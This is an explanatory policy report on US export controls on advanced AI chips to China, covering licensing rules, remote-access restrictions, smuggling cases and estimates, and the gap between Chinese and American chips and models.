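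Under one of the conditions, if the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may share model weights trained on them with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read strictly, this would stop a cloud customer from publishing its model for anyone to download. But the condition does not appear to cover a company that buys H200s for its own use, so the PLA could still download that company's published models. Even where the condition applies, BIS would struggle to prove which chips a Chinese developer had used to train a particular model.

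The policy covers only exports from the United States. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in its data centre in Kuala Lumpur, even though American officials could probably inspect the Malaysian site more easily. This makes little sense as a safeguard against military use but more sense as a way of managing sales, since chips that pass through the United States are easier to test, count and charge a fee on.

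The stated aim also differs from that of the 2022 rule. BIS wrote that the conditions should keep computing capability in the destination country from exceeding US capability or supply. The policy is meant to keep the United States ahead while accepting that China will get more computing power. It protects that lead only partly, because the cap applies to each product separately and does not cover chips that China makes itself or obtains by other routes.

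BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year, but a single application can cover a very large shipment. The effect on Chinese computing power therefore depends more on how officials use their discretion than on the thresholds.

### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company that cannot import accelerators may be able to buy them for a data centre abroad or rent them there from someone else. American rules dealt with buying first, and the licence requirement has applied to Chinese companies abroad since 17 November 2023.

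Renting chips stayed outside the rules for longer because export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip receives only its results. BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent H100s to a company in Shanghai that would have needed a licence to import even one.

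The Biden administration's last major attempt to control computing power abroad was the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. It would have required licences worldwide for the most advanced chips, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could receive. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* explains that the rule also covered the weights of closed AI models, whose developers do not publish them. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

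The rule remained in the regulations for another year and a half, which caused much confusion. It had moved the requirement for Chinese companies abroad into a new part of the regulations, and when BIS stopped enforcing that part, exporters asked whether the older requirement had gone too. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that the older requirement had been in force all along. BIS told data-centre operators acting in good faith that, until further notice, they did not have to stop using chips they already had. Some exporters may have misread the law in the meantime, and others may have taken advantage of the confusion.

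### The remote-access rule

In November 2026, an interim final rule from BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule and placed the first broad restriction on renting. Interim final rules take effect before the public has commented on them. BIS normally writes its own regulations, but a BIS press release (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed this one. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

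In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), officials repeat the argument of the earlier rules about weapons development, and also cite cyber-espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" throughout, because of an executive order.)

The rule requires a licence to supply a chip if the supplier knows that a data centre will use it to provide "significant" computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. It does not declare the renting itself to be an export. Officials review licence applications case by case. Under export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

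"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. For the H100,

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

so a data centre can provide 757 H100s without a licence, but not 758. The same number applies to the H200, which has the same TPP. For the B200, the limit is 333 chips. Adding up the TPP of all the chips avoids part of the old problem, because a data centre gains nothing by using a larger number of weaker ones. But TPP still does not measure memory, so an H200 counts the same as an H100 even though it can run a large language model considerably faster.

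The limit is fairly generous for military purposes. On the assumptions used earlier, 757 H100s could train the 100-billion-weight language model in about seven and a half months, compared with three months on 2,000 chips. The limit is 47 times the sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025. Developers of the largest models need far more than 757 chips and will find it hard to stay below the limit, but someone adapting an existing model or running simulations may never come near it. Wiley Rein notes that the new rule narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. Small rentals therefore remain largely outside the controls, although other rules may still prevent American companies from knowingly helping Chinese military intelligence.

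Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes several provisions against evasion. An operator has to add together the computing power of data centres that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data as a single system. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a Malaysian operator that bought H100s for local customers needs a licence to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, even if it bought the chips second-hand. It still needs one if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because BIS does not apply its usual exemption for foreign products with only a little American content here.

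A customer might still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would work well for running a model, since each site can use its own copy, but less well for training, because the chips would have to keep exchanging results over long distances. Any connection built for that purpose might also lead BIS to count the sites' computing power together. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and how BIS adds up computing power in their comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

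The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose products or videos for each user. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. That is reasonable about the software itself, but a large social media company may use the same kind of accelerator for recommendations and for language models, and outsiders cannot easily tell which a rented chip is running.

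Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. In December 2026, large rentals may therefore still be running lawfully without one. Data centres that continue without a licence after the deadline will "face future export restrictions", but BIS has not said how severe these would be. An operator that does not plan to buy more American chips might take the risk, but most will need new chips, spare parts or software within a few years. It is too early to tell how many will stop.

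### Five more countries and the foundries

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion, even if the buyer has no known connection to China. American companies are exempt as long as the seller reports the sale, so an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The exemption covers only the destination, so an American company still needs a licence to rent more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers from a Malaysian data centre.

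Like the diffusion rule, the list controls sales to countries that are not themselves adversaries, but it covers five named countries instead of most of the world. Smugglers could move to a sixth country, and BIS's power to add countries quickly is presumably meant to deter this. BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the American export control system.

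The rule also covers foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Unlike Nvidia, which knows the TPP of its own products, a foundry receives only the pattern to print and may not know how fast the finished chip will be or who the real customer is. Huawei exploited this by using other design companies to get TSMC to make its Ascend chips. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise.

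They can do so if BIS has approved the chip's designer or the designer meets the criteria to count as "authorized". Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company can confirm that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a leading accelerator. The 2025 rule set the main limit at 30 billion, while an H100 has 80 billion. A transistor count is harder for a customer to disguise than a performance figure, because the foundry can estimate it from the area of silicon it has made.

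Designers from friendly countries counted as authorized automatically for a transitional period, which BIS (2026) extended in April, four days before it was due to end. The November rule is stricter for designers that are based in countries that need a licence for AI chips, or that have parent companies there. If such a designer lacks approval or authorization, the foundry now has fewer ways to show that the designer's chip is harmless. For China, the main effect is to block the use of front companies in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. But honest chip designers in those countries, including ones that make chips for phones or cars, may have to wait for American approval before a foundry will take their orders.

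### Subsidiaries of listed companies

The Entity List has traditionally applied only to the organisations it names. A legally separate subsidiary was not covered unless BIS listed it too, so a listed company could set up a new firm and buy through that. At the end of September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations. Their stakes are added together, so a company would be covered if two listed companies each owned 25 per cent of it.

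This affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no security reason for the extension, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) describes as part of the truce.

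China made a matching concession. In April 2025, it banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to 16 American organisations, and it later suspended the ban. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Chinese commerce ministry also extended its suspension by two months, citing the latest round of trade talks. The two governments are therefore now bargaining over a rule meant to stop listed companies from evading controls.

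The suspension barely affects accelerators, because every Chinese company, listed or not, needs a licence for them. It matters more for goods below the performance thresholds, such as edge modules, ordinary electronics and some older chipmaking tools, which often need a licence only for certain buyers. A listed drone maker cannot freely buy a Jetson, but its unlisted subsidiary usually can, as long as the seller does not know that the module is meant for the parent or a forbidden use. This may be the most important gap in the rules on China for the small AI weapons that need no data-centre chips on board, and it will remain until at least 10 January.

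## How do restricted chips still reach China?

Restricted chips that reach China without a licence have usually first been sold in an ordinary sale outside China. Nvidia sells some accelerators directly to their users. Others pass through server makers such as Super Micro and Dell, a few large distributors and then many small resellers around the world, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Any buyer along the way can order more servers than it needs and send the rest to China.

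Much of the known traffic has gone through Southeast Asia, where most buyers needed no American licence until November 2026. C4ADS (2026) used trade records to trace 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total and averaged about $270,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Prosecutors describe far larger cases.

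Restricted chips are sold fairly openly within China because Chinese law does not forbid it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a 2024 Wall Street Journal count of more than 70 distributors and a seller who told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Small local firms like these supplied several of the universities and state laboratories with military ties, so those buyers did not need to smuggle chips themselves.

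Some of the sellers are unlikely technology companies. According to Chinese financing filings, an online alcohol retailer's subsidiary sold banned Nvidia servers to a distributor of drones, which rents them out inside China to Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi language models. Moonshot disputes the filings, which Grunewald (2026) describes in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

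Chinese companies also rent chips that stay abroad. The Singapore company Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. Until the remote-access rule of November 2026, such rentals were generally lawful at any size if the chips' owner and its ultimate parent both had their headquarters outside China. The real owner can be hard to identify. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which Grunewald says looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips.

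### Estimates of scale

Researchers compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's dense 8-bit speed by that of an H100. For most accelerators, dividing the chips' TPPs gives the same answer. An A100 counts as about 0.3 H100-equivalents and a B200 as about 2.3.

In an early estimate, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers multiplied the likely number of Chinese sellers by the likely number of chips per seller, neither of which is known well. They estimated that smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

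Epoch AI's estimate from April 2026 covers 2024 and 2025 and combines two methods. One follows CNAS in counting sellers. The other starts from alleged cases of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and allows for the cases that nobody has discovered:

total smuggled = known chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Estimates of the total number of chips smuggled depend heavily on the share that investigators detect. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, but 2 million at 10 per cent. Epoch AI uses a central value of about 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

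The list of cases is also less reliable than its length suggests. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000, almost nine-tenths. Epoch AI counted the two separately, but prosecutors now allege that some of the diverted Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed and its customers, so some chips may have been counted twice. No court has yet ruled on how many chips either case involved.

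ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by projecting the CNAS figure forward. Epoch AI also borrowed part of CNAS's method, so the closeness of these estimates is weak evidence that any of them is right.

The highest figure comes from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (cited in Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). This excludes the slower chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A Tom's Hardware article, *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, converts the 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million chips, at one kilowatt each. Including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, an H100 probably needs about 1.4 kilowatts and a B200 about 2. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would power about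 1.1 million H100s, or 750,000 B200s, which together would have the computing power of 1.7 million H100s.

SemiAnalysis shares the model behind this figure only with paying customers, but it has published some supporting trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there, mostly because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures. The prices are more suspicious, because in 2026 the average server that China imported from Malaysia or Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000, far more than an ordinary one.

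Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. That would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If each held eight B200s, together they would have the computing power of about 500,000 H100s. The true number must be lower, since the customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to send to China.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a similar gap for earlier years. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the difference is smuggled chips, and they cost about as much as those in the Super Micro case, it amounts to roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. This is reasonably consistent with Epoch AI's larger total, since Malaysia is only one of several routes.

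Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures, and found Chinese data-centre projects worth more than 23 billion yuan (over $3 billion) built around restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). The review is better evidence of demand than of smuggling, because some of the projects exist only on paper, and Reuters could not tell whether the thousands of Nvidia chips that one site in Gansu province expected by the end of the year had arrived. The total also includes buildings and power systems. Even if all the money went on chips, it would buy only 60,000 to 120,000 H100s at $25,000 to $50,000 each.

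| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | Share of China's AI compute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 100,000 | about 10% of training capacity acquired that year | Number and size of sellers uncertain |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | about a sixth | Projects the CNAS figure forward |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | a quarter to a third | Share of smuggling detected is a guess |
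| SemiAnalysis | To late 2026 | 1.1–1.7 million | perhaps a third to a half | Private model; conversion depends on the mix of chips |
| Reuters, in AsiaOne | Projects found by November 2026 | at most 60,000–120,000 | a few per cent | Includes buildings and mere plans |

The shares depend on what counts as China's compute. Epoch AI's figure is a third of the chips inside the country, which total somewhat under 2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of 2.7 to 2.8 million, including Western cloud computing used by Chinese customers, and Epoch AI's figure is about a quarter of that total. The share for SemiAnalysis is rougher still, because it is based on a total that adds as many as 700,000 H100-equivalents for the chips Huawei has made in 2026. Grunewald, who also worked on the CNAS estimate, thinks smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together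 make up almost half of China's AI compute.

Sales figures also suggest that many chips arrive by other routes. Nvidia said in August 2026 that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market, but the market research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still had 34 per cent of Chinese accelerator shipments in the first half of the year. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licensing policy. Smuggling could explain much of the difference, but IDC may also have counted weaker Nvidia cards that need no licence.

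### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

American prosecutions in 2025 involved hundreds or thousands of chips. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s that, according to a plea deal, reached China through a company called Hao Global; about 1,600 H100s in a case against ALX Solutions; and 400 A100s in another case. In a much larger case in March 2026, prosecutors accused Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two other men linked to the company of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China.

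The nominal buyer was a company in Southeast Asia, reportedly OBON of Bangkok. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Prosecutors say the conspirators showed inspectors non-working replicas after the real servers had left for China. Epoch AI notes that the March indictment gives a definite figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

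One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The court has moved his trial from November to March 2027 (Ron Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026).

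On 8 December 2026, the Justice Department unsealed a new indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, whose Chinese electronics company makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao used his companies as a front for orders from Megaspeed and customers in China, some of whom had ties to the military, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). If the allegation is true, a supplier to the missile industry helped bring in the chips, but this would not show that anyone used them to design a missile, since prosecutors say Shao was buying for others.

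The new indictment names Shao, Liaw and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang as defendants, but not Megaspeed, although American officials have been investigating the company since 2024. According to Greenwood and Cameron in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Officials then inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive at the time, Alice Huang, before the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation. Since February 2025, Singapore has separately been investigating possible false declarations in server purchases.

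Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the American government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all the rest by visiting more warehouses, but didn't say how many chips it found there. It also told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Grunewald, who sets out this evidence of smuggling, considers it weaker than the evidence that Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese companies.

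### What Nvidia has acknowledged

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China through a complicated supply chain. "Along the path, there are sources of leakages," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026). In May 2025 he had said that he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China, and he had argued for years that Washington should let Nvidia sell more there. Two days before he spoke to the Senate committee, members of the House of Representatives questioned him for nearly twelve hours, and CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports that he largely replied that he did not know or could not recall.

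Huang still says that Nvidia never knowingly diverted a chip, and he said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not improperly diverted any. He had resigned on 12 November over his relationship with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, but was back in his post by the time of the Senate hearing. The episode matters for export policy mainly because he was the best-known opponent of tighter controls. The Republican chairman of the House committee on China said afterwards that Huang's credibility on national security had "taken a serious hit".

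Nvidia had begun to tighten its own rules before the hearings. It reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This limit should reduce rentals to Chinese customers, but it does little to stop companies that lie about where their servers are.

### Why enforcement is hard

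Huang's word "knowingly" matters in law. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a reseller sells their chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. A seller that sees warning signs must ask questions. In most of the cases Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for, which looks like a warning sign. But a fast-growing cloud company also orders more chips than it has customers for, and prosecutors have to show what the seller understood at the time.

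American law also applies to the foreign companies that resell the chips, but it is hard to enforce abroad. BIS can fine a company in Malaysia or Hong Kong on its own authority, but the Justice Department needs an arrest or an extradition to put someone on trial. To trace the chips, officials need records from each company that has owned them, and they usually need another government's help to get those records. China has no reason to help, and a reseller there who never travels abroad has little to fear from an American indictment.

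BIS has few people for this work, and Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, which would also have to cover its other work, including the controls on Russia. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth more than five times that amount.

Inspectors also lack a reliable list of what they should find. Export filings show how many chips a company has received, but not how many it should still have or where they are. BIS requires inventory records only from data centres in one special programme. Without a list of serial numbers, an inspector who sees 5,000 servers cannot easily tell whether there should be 6,000. The replicas in the Super Micro case show that even a visit to the right building can mislead. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors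 to check that the machines work, and also assess ways to verify a chip's location remotely.

Investigations take so long that most of the chips are gone by the time anyone faces charges. Officials were suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024, but Nvidia kept selling to it until June 2025. An indictment can deter future smugglers and reveal earlier shipments, but it does not recover the chips already smuggled.

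### Do the leaks defeat the controls?

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggling gave China about 55 per cent more computing power by the end of 2025 than it would have had from lawful imports and its own factories. This is a serious failure of enforcement, which critics of the controls can cite. Defenders can point out that the smuggled compute, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, was only about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, or roughly what the American company xAI had at the time. If the controls had no effect, Chinese technology companies would surely have bought far more.

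Prices also suggest that the controls have some effect. Epoch AI found that resellers charge up to twice the manufacturer's price. One broker charged $103 million for chips that normally sell for about $50 million, and another charged $230 million for $180 million worth. Buyers would not pay this premium if they could easily get the chips elsewhere. They also seem to prefer legal chips to smuggled ones, even when the legal ones are weaker. When the US lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, demand on the grey market appeared to fall.

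Smuggling also tends to deliver chips in small batches. The largest order that Epoch AI attributes to a single broker was 4,800 chips, while training the largest models takes many times that number, all linked together in one place. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, however, may each have involved tens of thousands of chips. Even so, a developer that depends on smugglers cannot count on a delivery date, a warranty or a matching second batch.

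Renting avoids most of these problems, and SemiAnalysis would rather see Chinese companies rent chips abroad than own them. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel et al., 2026) argues that the United States can monitor rented chips and cut off access almost at once, while American companies keep the profits. This is a better argument against smuggling than for renting, because a model trained on rented chips can be copied to China before anyone cuts off access. It does suggest a risk in the new limits on rental, since customers who can no longer rent may pay smugglers more. Smugglers may also have fewer chips to divert, because Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

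The higher price of smuggled chips restrains a large commercial developer far more than it does the army. If a smuggled H100 costs $50,000 instead of $25,000, a company that wants 100,000 of them would have to spend another $2.5 billion. For the sixteen H100s that a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025, the extra cost would be $400,000, which is unlikely to stop an important military project.

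## Have the controls slowed China's AI and chip industry?

China has far less AI compute than the United States, and its best chips are about four years behind Nvidia's, yet its best AI models trail American ones by only about four to eight months. People who think the controls have worked usually cite the gaps in compute and chips, while those who think they have failed usually cite the models.

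| Outcome | China | United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | about 10% | 72% | 7 times |
| AI chip output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) | 26 times |
| Speed of a leading chip on 4-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) | nearly 7 times |
| Models of similar ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |

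China would have trailed on some of these measures anyway, so none of the gaps is simply the effect of the controls.

### Compute

The shares of compute come from Epoch AI, whose researchers used customs records and included Chinese-made chips. Chinese data centres are harder to count than American ones, and a Federal Reserve (2026) analysis treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only systems that researchers could verify. But China's true share is unlikely to be several times higher. At the end of 2025, the chips inside China, including smuggled ones, came to just under 2 million H100-equivalents, a little over a tenth of the world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

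The gap in computing power is even wider between the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent as many as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The Huawei site's computers draw 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.4 with H100s and 0.9 with B200s. China can probably find the extra power more easily than better chips.

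### Huawei's output

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI. The gap in computing power is wider, because the average Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as powerful. Huawei's computing power has also grown more slowly than the number of chips it makes. That number has almost doubled since 2025, but the new Ascend 950 is equivalent to only half an H100, while the older 910C is equivalent to about 0.8. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

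Bresnick gave a lower figure for Huawei in June 2026, writing that the company would reportedly make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips this year, with less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity its American competitors produce. The 750,000 matches reported plans for one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR. At half an H100 each, those chips come to about 380,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 per cent of Nvidia's output. Nvidia accounts for a little over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon account for most of the rest. If this year's new chips are split the same way, American companies will produce up to 38 million H100-equivalents, and the 950PR chips will equal about 1 per cent of that.

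Bresnick's percentage is therefore about right for that one chip, but it leaves out half of the chips Huawei will make. Huawei's total output is almost 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or a little over 2 per cent of all American companies' output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute, which would put China's output at roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

A little over two-fifths of Huawei's computing power this year depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Once the stockpile is gone, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. This is best read as a low forecast, because it counts only chips with Chinese HBM and leaves out those with cheaper, slower memory, such as the 950PR. These slower-memory chips provide more of Huawei's computing power in 2026 than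 the chips with Chinese HBM do. Huawei's published plans don't include more of them, but the company could change its plans. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be only 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when price is taken into account. If Huawei's 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, the B300 does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two offer the same memory speed per dollar. This makes Huawei's chips more competitive for running models than for training them. The gap in raw speed is growing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. The first Huawei Ascend chip that should come close to Nvidia's late-2024 B200 is due in late 2028.

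Huawei hopes to make up for SMIC's lack of EUV machines by stacking layers of transistors. Huawei says its first stacked phone chip, in 2026, fits 54 per cent more transistors into the same area. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because they run hotter and are more likely to contain a defect, and Huawei doesn't plan to stack its Ascend chips until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028.

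### How far behind are Chinese models?

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The main official estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI estimates a model's general ability from its results on many tests, then looks for the American model that reached the same level earlier.

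CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind leading American models. In DeepSeek's own tests, it matched American models released only two months before it. CAISI is part of the American government, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of the tests are private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on their answers.

The average combines very different results on different kinds of task. On one set of school mathematics competition problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent, but a test on which every good model scores above 90 per cent can't show much of a gap. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

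*CAISI's Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (2026)* found a smaller lag for a model that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released in June 2026. The model matched an American model from six months earlier in general ability and one from four months earlier in cyberattack and defence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found a similar narrowing. The institute put the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

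In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on which answers people prefer. Axios covered the release under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The British and American institutes then tested Kimi on harder tasks. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi got to step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 known software flaws, the American models took full control of the program about 20 times on average, and Kimi never did.

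The Next Web (2026) reports that in March the best American model scored 1,503 in the same kind of preference ranking, and the best Chinese one 1,464. With a 39-point lead, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Some sources give the gap as less than 3 per cent, since 39 points is 2.7 per cent of the Chinese score. That percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 to every score would shrink it without changing any model. The lead is small, but the ranking is weak evidence of how the models compare on long technical tasks. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

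### Why the lag is so short

A lab with a seventh of the compute doesn't fall seven times as far behind. Compute grows quickly, and better methods let developers do more with it each year. If both countries improve at the same pace,

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

where effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Suppose hardware grows 2.5 times a year, as worldwide chip sales have, and methods become three times as efficient, which is an assumption. Effective compute then grows 7.5 times a year.

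| American advantage in compute | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 to 7 months |
| 7 times | about 12 months |
| 25 times | about 19 months |

On these assumptions, even a 25-fold advantage in effective compute would put the leading American labs less than two years ahead of their Chinese rivals. An advantage of only two to four times would produce the measured lag of four to eight months.

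Part of the explanation is that much American compute is used outside the top AI labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the same is true of a lot of the world's AI compute, so the compute gap between the countries is larger than the gap between their top labs. The top labs could take a much larger share within a few years. If American labs do so faster than Chinese ones, the lag could grow even if the two countries' shares of world compute stay the same.

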